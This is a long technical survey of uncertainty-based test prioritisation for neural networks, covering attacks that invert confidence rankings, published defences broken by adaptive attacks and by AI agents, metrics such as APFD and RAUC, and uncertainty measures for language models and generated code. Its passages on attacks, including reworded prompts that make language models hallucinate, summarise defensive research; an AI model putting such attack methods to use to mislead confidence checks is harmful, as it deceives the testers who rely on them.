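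They measured the damage by keeping only the most confident answers, calculating the error rate among them, and averaging that rate over every possible share of answers kept. Ranking the answers at random gives a score equal to the network's ordinary error rate. In the following results, the attacker could see only the target network's predicted labels and used substitute networks instead. The limits are the largest permitted change to each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

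| Measure and network | Random ranking | Before the attack | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Softmax score, MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| Entropy over 30 dropout runs, MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, substitutes of other designs | 22.4% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
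| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, ResNet50 substitutes | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

ResNet50 did worst partly because the substitutes in that test were also ResNet50s. Dropout and ensembles did somewhat better, but at the larger limit their rankings were close to random or worse.

Full access to the network made the attack more damaging. EfficientNet, which gets 22.3% of the images wrong, went from an average of 6.9% to 55.3% at a limit of 0.005. If $e$ is the error rate, the worst possible ranking puts every wrong answer first and scores

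$$e + e \ln\frac{1}{e} = 0.223 + 0.223 \times 1.50 \approx 55.8\%$$

so the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. Among the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, nearly all were wrong.

This attack has two practical limits. The attacker must know which answers are wrong, or have another model that predicts the correct labels well. The changes to EfficientNet's images averaged only 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Saving the images in such a file might therefore weaken the attack.

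Other researchers have produced similar effects. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), a network still labelled an attacked image of a Samoyed correctly, but with a score of only 2.3%. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends such attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where even very small changes often flip the label by accident. Proofs of local robustness do not rule out these attacks, because they guarantee only that the label stays the same. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards also certifying limits on confidence for medical images.

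### Defences tested since 2025

Most later defences have been broken too, like the ten from 2017. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and then all of another thirteen. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Defences for language models have had similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

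*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found partial exceptions among defences against printed patterns that hide objects from a detection system. Adaptive attacks bypassed many of these defences, but defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. But randomness can simply make the attacker's search harder to run, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, so a better attack might still succeed.

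*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) monitors the sequence of queries that a user sends, since an attacker without a copy of the network usually has to try many similar images. Two standard attacks never succeeded against this detector, but they beat an earlier detector of the same type 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet. An adaptive attack succeeded only by adding a lot of visible noise. The method does not protect against an attacker who can test images privately on a copy of the network.

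Adaptive testing is now more common in papers on detectors. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026) includes attacks in its final evaluation that target the classifier and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* recommends that researchers also check how much the attack changes the input and report how often it fools the classifier, so that a weak attack does not make a detector look strong.

Such tests used to require an expert for each defence, but AI agents can now do some of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 published defence implementations. The best agent broke 21%, and an ensemble of agents in the conference version broke 37%. One of the main agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so current agents would probably break more.

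### Testing without an opponent

When a tester ranks recorded photographs by uncertainty, usually nobody has altered them to deceive the ranking, so a successful adaptive attack does not show that the ranking misses ordinary failures. Feng and colleagues' own results support this point, since rejecting uncertain images worked well on unaltered and randomly noisy pictures. Galil and El-Yaniv give another supporting example, a ResNet18 that was about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 overall and 99.5% accurate on the 80% of test images with the highest softmax scores. It misclassified roughly 500 of the 10,000 test images, but only about 40 of the 8,000 with the highest scores. A tester who checked the other 2,000 would have found about 460 failures, or 92% of the total.

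By the same reasoning, PCS's success against BIM and C&W is irrelevant to such a tester, so the case for ranking by uncertainty must depend on how well it finds ordinary mistakes.

The reply fails when the people who supply the inputs benefit from particular answers. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants the company to fail could make likely defaulters look like the safest customers without lowering the model's accuracy, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack. Arce and colleagues give the example of a winery that reports slightly altered measurements to a rating agency. In their experiment, the alterations raised the model's estimated chance that the wine's quality score exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. In related tests, an attacker who did not know the network's design did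 nearly as well as one who knew everything.

In such cases, the recorded inputs already contain the attack, and the altered ones may rank among the most confident, which the tester checks last. The tester can still find these failures by checking a random sample, because an attacker who manipulates only the confidence cannot influence which inputs the sample includes.

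## Comparisons of methods for choosing which inputs to label

A system in use can record inputs much faster than people can label them. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. (This is a different Feng from the one who re-examined Bayesian networks.) Medical images cost even more per label because only specialists can read them. In test prioritisation, a computer scores every unlabelled input, usually in seconds or minutes, and people label the inputs in order, starting with the most suspicious, until the budget runs out.

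### How researchers score a ranking

The standard score is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For $n$ inputs, of which $k$ are failures at positions $o_1, \dots, o_k$ in the ranking,

$$APFD = 1 - \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_k}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

Suppose a tester ranks ten inputs and the first and third turn out to be failures. The score is

$$1 - \frac{1 + 3}{2 \times 10} + \frac{1}{20} = 0.85$$

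A random order scores 0.5 on average. The best possible score here is 0.90, when the two failures come first, and the worst is 0.10. In general, if a share $f$ of the inputs fail, the score lies between $f/2$ and $1 - f/2$, so a perfect ranking scores lower for a network that makes more mistakes.

Rescaling APFD to run from 0 to 1 removes this effect and gives exactly the AUC-ROC:

$$\text{AUC-ROC} = \frac{APFD - f/2}{1 - f}$$

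For the ten inputs, this is $0.75 / 0.80 \approx 0.94$. Counting pairs gives the same answer because the ranking puts a failure ahead of a correct case in 15 of the 16 possible pairs.

### DeepGini

Feng and colleagues' method, DeepGini, ranks inputs by the Gini impurity of the softmax output, from highest to lowest. In their example, four inputs have the outputs A (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), B (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), C (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and D (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The impurities are 0.62, 0.34, 0.54 and 0.64, so the tester labels D first, then A, C and B. Ranking by entropy, PCS or the top score would give the same order.

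One study compared DeepGini with rankings based on neuron coverage and surprise, using four image datasets. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, DeepGini scored 0.984 on a rescaled APFD, and the other methods scored between 0.023 and 0.658. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds, while one ranking by *k*-multisection coverage took more than nine hours.

The lowest score, 0.023, is suspicious. The method that received it repeatedly picks the input that adds the most top-*k* coverage. It runs out of new neurons to cover after at most 86 of the 10,000 images and should then order the rest at random, which would give a score near 0.5. Instead, nearly all the failures came last, so the remaining images were probably not in random order. A method of this type scored 0.4975 in a later replication.

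### Weiss and Tonella's replication

Weiss and Tonella carried out that replication, writing their own code without consulting the original. They compared 39 methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, which the network sorts into positive and negative. Because randomness in training can affect the results, they trained 100 networks for each dataset.

They also replaced the adversarial examples in the original tests with corrupted inputs, because attacks that stop at the class boundary make the softmax measures look better than they are. The corruptions included noise, blur and changed brightness in pictures, and typing errors and wrong autocorrections in reviews. The table shows the average APFD in percent, first for ordinary inputs and then for a mixture of ordinary and corrupted ones.

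| Method | MNIST | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| One minus the top score | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| PCS | 98.2 / 88.6 | 86.3 / 71.8 | 70.6 / 68.5 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Entropy | 98.2 / 87.3 | 86.0 / 72.5 | 71.0 / 69.0 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Variation ratio, 200 dropout runs | 97.4 / 90.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 | no result | 60.4 / 56.6 |
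| Surprise adequacy, distance form | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 |

DeepGini clearly beat coverage and surprise, as Feng and colleagues had found. But it was no better than the simplest measure, one minus the top score. Both scored 98.22% on ordinary MNIST, and Weiss and Tonella found no significant differences among the four softmax measures. (With two classes, as in the film reviews, the four always agree.)

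A score of 98.22% on MNIST means the networks' mistakes had an average rank of about 180 among 10,000 images. The networks made about 85 mistakes, so a perfect ranking would have given an average rank of about 43. A random order would have given about 5,000.

DeepGini's MNIST score fell to 87.80% on corrupted images, compared with more than 98% on the original study's mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. The larger share of failures slightly lowers the highest possible score, but it doesn't explain the fall, because the AUC-ROC also drops to about 0.90. The original study's test data therefore overstated how well DeepGini works on corrupted images.

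Ranking by neuron coverage scored 39% to 44% on ordinary MNIST, depending on the variant, which is worse than a random order. It scored 26.5% on the film reviews. Reversing a ranking turns a score of $s$ into $1 - s$, so labelling the reviews with the lowest coverage first would have scored 73.5%, the same as DeepGini. Coverage may partly measure confidence here, because a confident network may have an output above 0.75 that counts as a covered neuron.

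### Disagreement between stages of training

Liu and colleagues tried to improve on softmax scores with information from the network's training. Developers often save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. If the checkpoints give different answers for an input, the final answer may be unreliable. Their method, NCIP ("neural-collapse-inspired prioritization"), works in three steps.

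1. It selects 30 checkpoints. In the last layer, each class has its own list of weights. Late in training these lists tend to spread out at nearly equal angles, a pattern known as neural collapse. NCIP measures how unequal the angles are at each checkpoint. Starting with the final checkpoint, it repeatedly adds the one whose value differs most from those already selected.
2. For each input, it calculates how far the softmax output of each selected checkpoint is from the final one. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class scores. If the final output is (0.9, 0.1) and an earlier one is (0.4, 0.6), the distance is 0.5. NCIP averages these distances.
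3. It puts this average and one minus the final PCS on a common scale and adds them. Inputs with the highest totals come first.

Liu and colleagues score rankings by RAUC (ratio of the area under the curve) instead of APFD. They add up the number of failures found after each label, then divide this sum by the sum for a perfect ranking. For the ten inputs above, the count is 1 after each of the first two labels and 2 after each of the other eight, so the sum is 18. The sum for a perfect ranking is 19, so the RAUC is 18/19, or about 0.95, compared with an APFD of 0.85. A perfect ranking always has an RAUC of 1, but a random order scores more than 0.5, and its score rises with the share of failures.

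For a ResNet-18 that misclassified about 446 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, NCIP had an RAUC of 0.952 and DeepGini 0.942. On average, NCIP ranked the misclassified images about 690th and DeepGini about 790th, while a perfect ranking would have put them about 220th. NCIP had the best RAUC on 13 of 14 combinations of network and dataset. When Liu and colleagues looked only at the first 500 inputs, which matter more to a tester with a small budget, it was best on nine.

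How checkpoints are selected seems to matter more than disagreement itself. With a less careful selection and no PCS term, disagreement averaged 0.885 over the 14 combinations, hardly more than DeepGini's 0.883. Selecting checkpoints by their angles raised the average to 0.903, and adding PCS raised it to 0.909. The largest gain over DeepGini was on film reviews classified by a transformer (0.844 against 0.725). NCIP requires the saved checkpoints, which outside testers rarely have.

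### The dual score and other recent methods

Li and colleagues tested their combination of ambiguity and atypicality on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial versions of six image and text datasets. They compared it with 23 baselines, though not all of them ran in every case. Their method had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second best in the other four. The gains on ordinary data were small. On CIFAR-10, for example, it scored 78.8%, against 77.2% for both DeepGini and PCS.

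The differences were larger on adversarial data. DeepGini scored 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.3% on house numbers, no better than a random order, while the dual score reached 55.6% and 65.8%. The attacks included BIM and PGD, which can leave the network with high confidence in wrong predictions. Plain neuron coverage scored 69.4% on the attacked house numbers, higher than the dual score, but this is weak evidence for using it because it scored only 31.9% on ordinary clothing pictures.

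Li and colleagues were surprised by how well the older measures compared with other recent methods. PCS and entropy each had an average rank of 5.8, while recent methods designed for prioritisation, apart from their own, had average ranks from 5.8 to 10.7, although most need more information and computing time.

Some published gains have not carried over to new tests. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) ranks images by how much the neurons' outputs change when the image is slightly altered, for example by rotating or blurring it. In an MNIST experiment that selected 5% of the images, 81.8% of those selected were failures, reported as 20% more than with earlier methods. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the same method scored 53.4% on ordinary CIFAR-10 and 57.0% on clothing, far below DeepGini. This may be partly because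 Huang and colleagues' own test images had been altered in such ways.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) similarly complained, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, that researchers had evaluated promising methods only in simple scenarios. The journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (2025), adds that a method can do worse than random selection if it uses an inappropriate layer of the network.

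The scores also depend heavily on the network being tested. The table below lists DeepGini's published scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, converted to approximate AUC-ROC values.

| Study | Accuracy of the network | Published score | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and Tonella | 69% | APFD 70.9% | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 80% | APFD 77.2% | 0.84 |
| Liu and colleagues, VGG-11 | 89% | RAUC 0.909 | 0.90 |
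| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 96% | RAUC 0.942 | 0.94 |

DeepGini ranked the images better for the more accurate networks, but four networks that also differ in design and training are too few to establish a rule. The gap between the first and last rows is much larger than the gap between DeepGini and the newer methods within either 2026 study, so comparing scores from different studies is a poor way to choose a method.

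### Conflicting results for dropout

In Weiss and Tonella's study, dropout had the best scores in the table on corrupted digits and clothing. It trailed the softmax measures slightly on ordinary digits and clothing, and badly on film reviews. An earlier paper, *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), also recommended measures based on dropout and softmax scores. These measures had a correlation with misclassification of about 0.4 on real data and about 0.6 when the data included adversarial examples.

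Liu and colleagues' results for dropout were much worse on some networks. These are RAUC values on ordinary inputs:

| Network and dataset | Random order | Dropout | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.575 | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.513 | 0.785 | 0.982 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.528 | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.560 | 0.487 | 0.890 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 0.561 | 0.510 | 0.887 |
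| Transformer, news articles | 0.541 | 0.830 | 0.828 |

The two studies are compatible on ordinary MNIST, where dropout does reasonably well but worse than PCS. The results on CIFAR-100 are harder to explain. Dropout did worse there than a random order, which an uninformative measure would have matched, so it must have tended to assign higher uncertainty to correctly classified images than to misclassified ones.

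One possible explanation is how the networks were trained. Weiss and Tonella switched on dropout layers that had been active in training, and they may have no CIFAR-10 result because that network lacked such layers. Developers usually train ResNets without dropout, so switching off units in one could do so much damage that the runs reveal little about how difficult the image is. Transformers are usually trained with dropout, which would fit the good result on news articles.

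However, Weiss and Tonella's network for film reviews was also a transformer, and dropout did badly on it. The settings may differ too. Weiss and Tonella took the variation ratio over 200 runs, while Liu and colleagues do not report the dropout rate, the number of runs or the layers affected. Training the same network with and without dropout, and ranking the same images at several dropout rates, would do much to resolve the conflict.

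### Confident mistakes and when to stop labelling

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DeepGini misses confident mistakes, as every ranking by softmax scores does. The usual metrics for evaluating rankings, such as APFD, hardly reflect this weakness. If one of the 446 failures of Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 moved from position 500 to position 9,500, the APFD would drop by only about 0.002, even if that failure were the most dangerous.

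NCIP can catch a confident mistake if earlier checkpoints disagreed with the final one, and the dual score can catch one if the image looks unlike the training images of its class. Neither method helps when the network made the same mistake throughout training and the image resembles those training images. Liu and colleagues give no separate results for failures with a high final PCS, so it is unclear how much of NCIP's improvement comes from catching confident mistakes.

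Mistakes on inputs with low uncertainty are also hard to find by other means. Suppose a tester has labelled the 1,000 most uncertain of 10,000 inputs, and 45 failures remain among the other 9,000. If the tester labels those at random, each failure will take about 200 labels to find.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, treat the decision to stop as a comparison of costs and benefits. If a label costs $c$ and finding a fault is worth $v$, the tester should stop when the estimated chance that the next label reveals a fault falls below

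$$\tau = \frac{c}{v}$$

If a label costs 10 cents and a fault is worth 2 dollars, the tester stops when fewer than one label in 20 reveals a fault. In experiments, this approach found 65% to 84% of the faults with 9% to 31% of the labelling budget. When inputs are ranked by uncertainty, the remaining faults are mostly those where the network was confident. The rule also depends on every fault having the same value $v$. A tester of a medical system might value one confident misdiagnosis more than a hundred errors on blurred scans that a doctor would check anyway.

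### Many failures with one cause

APFD and RAUC count every misclassified input as a separate fault. If a delivery robot misclassifies the same dirty sign in 200 consecutive frames, a ranking that puts all 200 first gets an excellent score, but the tester learns almost nothing new after labeling the first few.

*CAFD* counts groups of similar failures, using Aghababaeyan and colleagues' clustering method. It found 319 groups for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The 100 images ranked highest by CAFD's own method covered about 75 of these groups, compared with about 61 for DeepGini and about 55 for PCS. CAFD's method is a logistic regression that combines softmax scores, the distance to training images, and how often the network failed on training images with the same concepts, which it identifies using CLIP.

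PCS did particularly badly with more classes. On ImageNet, the first 500 images ranked by PCS covered about 275 groups, while the first 500 ranked by DeepGini covered about 380. PCS may have chosen more images with the same problem, found fewer failures, or both. For example, if the top two scores are 0.50 and 0.49 for one picture and 0.20 and 0.10 for another, PCS ranks the first picture higher because its top two scores are closer together. But if the scores are well calibrated, the model's answer is wrong half the time for the first picture and 80% of the time for the second. Scores as spread out as the second picture's are possible only with many classes, which is consistent with PCS doing worse when there are more classes.

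Liu and colleagues measure variety more simply, by counting the different pairs of correct and predicted classes, such as a cat classified as a dog. For a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, the first 5% of images contained 374 such pairs with NCIP and 360 with DeepGini. This count ignores the causes of errors, so a cat classified as a dog because of a leash and another because of poor light would count as the same type.

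Neither way of counting identifies causes reliably, but a tester can use either one to notice when the labels are becoming repetitive. The tester can then skip inputs that closely resemble failures already found.

### Retraining on the selected inputs

Labelled inputs can also serve as new training data. Feng and colleagues used each method to rank a set of adversarial examples, added the top 10% to the training data, and tested the retrained networks on other adversarial examples. Accuracy averaged 96% with DeepGini and 83% to 85% with the coverage methods. They did not test random selection, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from DeepGini rather than from training on any adversarial examples.

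Weiss and Tonella compared selection methods by retraining networks on inputs chosen from one half of the test data and measuring accuracy on the other half. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted clothing pictures, retraining on randomly selected inputs raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%. DeepGini beat random selection by 1.3 percentage points, and dropout, the best method in their table, beat it by 1.5. On ordinary inputs, no method in the table beat random selection by more than 0.3 points on any dataset.

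Other papers report larger benefits. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* reports improvements over random selection of up to 80% on one dataset and up to 29% on another. These are relative figures, so they are hard to compare with percentage points of accuracy. For retraining on the top 20% of inputs, Liu and colleagues report a range of 1.52% to 5.94%, which they describe both as NCIP's gain in accuracy and as its lead over other methods.

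The best inputs for finding failures may not be the best for retraining. In Weiss and Tonella's study, distance-based surprise adequacy was much worse than the softmax measures at finding failures but about as good at choosing training data. *RobOT*, a system that selects tests by their expected value for retraining against attacks, improved robustness by 50.65% more than DeepGini on average.

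## Experiments on language models

Some networks in the comparisons above sorted text into fixed classes. A language model such as GPT-4 instead generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each step resembles a classification, because a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability and the program usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A tester can therefore compute an entropy at each step, but it is harder to estimate from these entropies how likely the whole answer is to be wrong.

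### A true sentence can have a low probability

The probability of an answer $s$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole sentence has a probability of only $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$, even if it is true. Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities so that an answer doesn't look doubtful just because it is long.

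Averaging does not solve the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" all answer the same question correctly, so the probability is split among them. A model can give each sentence a low probability even when nearly all of its probability is on answers that name Paris. PCS is also unreliable here, because the second most likely sentence may be the same answer in other words.

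### Token-level and semantic entropy

Token-level entropy is the usual entropy of the softmax scores at one step, taken over all the tokens that could come next. It is high whenever several words would fit, including when they all lead to the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty about the meaning instead. They sample several answers to the same prompt and use a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other. Answers that imply each other form a group $c$, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

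$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

A simpler version, for models that don't reveal their probabilities, takes $P(c \mid x)$ to be the share of the sampled answers in the group. Suppose a tester asks which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets and gets five answers:

- "KRAS G12C."
- "It targets KRAS G12C."
- "The G12C mutant of KRAS."
- "KRAS G12D."
- "Its target is the G12D form of KRAS."

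The first three share one meaning (the correct one) and the last two share another, so

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

Counting each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If all five answers had meant G12C, semantic entropy would be 0, but the entropy over wordings would still be 1.61.

The grouping can go wrong. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different in meaning, so it flagged a correct answer.

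### Finding wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple arithmetic problems, with ten samples per question and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUC-ROC across 30 combinations of task and model was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

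The questions probably favoured semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models otherwise made too few mistakes to study. A model that lacks the answer often guesses, and its guesses vary. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations, and say that their method does not address mistakes a model makes consistently.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Token-level entropy also carries some information about long texts. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports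 that it averaged 1.28 in passages of generated stories that contradicted the rest of the story, compared with 1.07 to 1.14 for whole stories. A tester cannot work out from these averages how many of the contradictions a cut-off would catch.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Repeated sampling has the same weakness as repeated dropout runs, because all the samples can agree on a wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's most likely answer and that answer is wrong. They compared how well several methods separate each type of error from correct answers. These are AUC-ROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

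| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy collapsed on these errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues picked them out by their lack of variation across samples. The other methods, which don't rely on sampling, also got worse, and that is more informative. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining failures.

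According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, and found an AUC-ROC of only 0.58.

### Activations and stated confidence

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is wrong. It needs labelled examples for training but no repeated sampling afterwards. On TruthfulQA, Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. Farquhar and colleagues had found that a simple probe scored 0.687, worse than semantic entropy, and did even worse on questions unlike its training data. Tan and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on held-out data, which may explain part of the improvement. Their probes also lost accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on another.

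Testers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number, even if they can see only its text output. But these numbers are hard to use with a cut-off. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used one dataset to choose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share those cut-offs caught on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table shows the average gap between the intended and actual shares for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points.

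| Method | Cut-off from TriviaQA | Cut-off from search queries | Cut-off from maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| A probe (SAPLMA) | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Cut-offs on stated confidence missed the intended share by a wide margin, even when the questions came from the same dataset. One likely reason is that models tend to give a few round numbers, so no cut-off catches exactly that share. As with image classifiers, a cut-off that works on one dataset may fail on another.

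### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects their mistakes, using two Qwen3 models in which a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems eight times. If $n$ of the answers to a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers agree is

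$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

If four of five wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", then $C = 12/20 = 0.6$. Reasoning raised the average of $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark. The average also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

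Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. A tester would therefore have fewer failures to find, but disagreement between samples would be a weaker sign of each failure. This doesn't prove that semantic entropy ranks failures worse in reasoning models, because their correct answers may also vary less.

For the smaller model, a high probability of the answer's tokens indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. An attack can cause a similar reversal in image classifiers, but this one occurred without an attack.

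Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 got 48% of difficult science questions wrong when more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the positions of the options.

### Choosing which prompts to check

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, applied selection methods from image classification to 17 language models that other developers had fine-tuned to detect duplicated code, security vulnerabilities or signs of poor maintenance. With a budget of 200 labels, random selection found about 41 failures in the duplication task. The DeepEST strategy found about 76 when guided by the top softmax score and 88 when guided by distance-based surprise adequacy. In the maintenance task, random selection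 found about 80 failures and the best strategy, also guided by surprise adequacy, found 126.

Uncertainty remained useful for finding failures, but surprise did much better than in Weiss and Tonella's comparison, where it was clearly worse than the softmax measures. The results varied a lot between tasks and models. Asgari and colleagues left out models that generate text because those models output sequences rather than single labels.

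Liu and colleagues tested NCIP, their ranking by disagreement between training checkpoints, on generated text. It scored 0.587 with GPT-2, compared with 0.596 for the best method, and 0.706 with OPT-125m, the highest score for that model. The results provide little evidence about current models because GPT-2 dates from 2019, OPT-125m dates from 2022, and each has only about 125 million parameters. A random order also scores above 0.5 on this measure, so 0.587 may be only a small improvement over random. Liu and colleagues counted an output as a failure if it shared too few words and word pairs with a reference text, which penalises good answers that are worded differently.

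Other methods choose prompts for a different purpose. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses uncertainty about meaning to decide which answers to label, in order to estimate average performance from as few as 70 labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to make such choices. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) does not use uncertainty and repeatedly picks the input least like those already tested.

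### Failures in generated code

Code is easier to compare than prose because a tester can run two programs and check whether their outputs match, instead of asking another model whether they mean the same thing. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sampled 12 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. They grouped programs that gave identical outputs on a set of generated test inputs. For seven models, semantic entropy over these groups had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.74 with the share of hidden tests that the programs passed. The correlation for entropy based on token probabilities ranged from −0.43 to 0.27, so for some models higher entropy was weakly associated with passing more tests.

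The way programs are grouped affects the results. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups them with symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths instead of running it on particular inputs. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, this performed much worse, partly because the analysis often timed out and then treated the programs as equivalent.

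Confident mistakes were also frequent in language models. Wei and colleagues sampled six programs per problem from each of two small models and looked at easy problems on which at least three programs were wrong. On 31% of these problems for one model and 49% for the other, five or six programs were wrong in the same way. When three programs came from each model, the figure fell to 6%. Mixing models also improved decisions about which programs to accept. With a cut-off that let through 5% of the failing programs, using semantic entropy from Qwen3-8B alone accepted 40% of the correct ones, and adding a second model raised this to 72%.

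*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) gives a reason why token-level entropy often does badly on code, and a correction that takes little compute. One wrong operator can break a program, but an average over all tokens hides it. If one token in a 100-token program has an entropy of 2 and the others have 0.05, the average is only 0.07, whereas the average of the five highest values is 0.44. On Qwen3-14B, this top-five average had an AUC-ROC of 0.728, the same as the best earlier method, which needs several samples and more than three times as much compute. Entropy scored 0.716 on code tokens but 0.375 on comment tokens, which is worse than guessing.

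Combining the top-five average with two other signals gave an AUC-ROC of 0.776 over five models, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method. The other signals were the agreement between ten plans for solving the problem and the share of self-written tests that the program failed. *Code-MUE* (2026), which also compares programs by running them, reports values above 0.85 on two benchmarks. The two papers used different models, so the higher values don't show that the *Code-MUE* method is better.

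### Misleading uncertainty

Small changes to a prompt can cause failures, much as small changes to pixels can. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and made models contradict the text they were supposed to use. Even the strongest model tested, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, performed substantially worse on the reworded questions.

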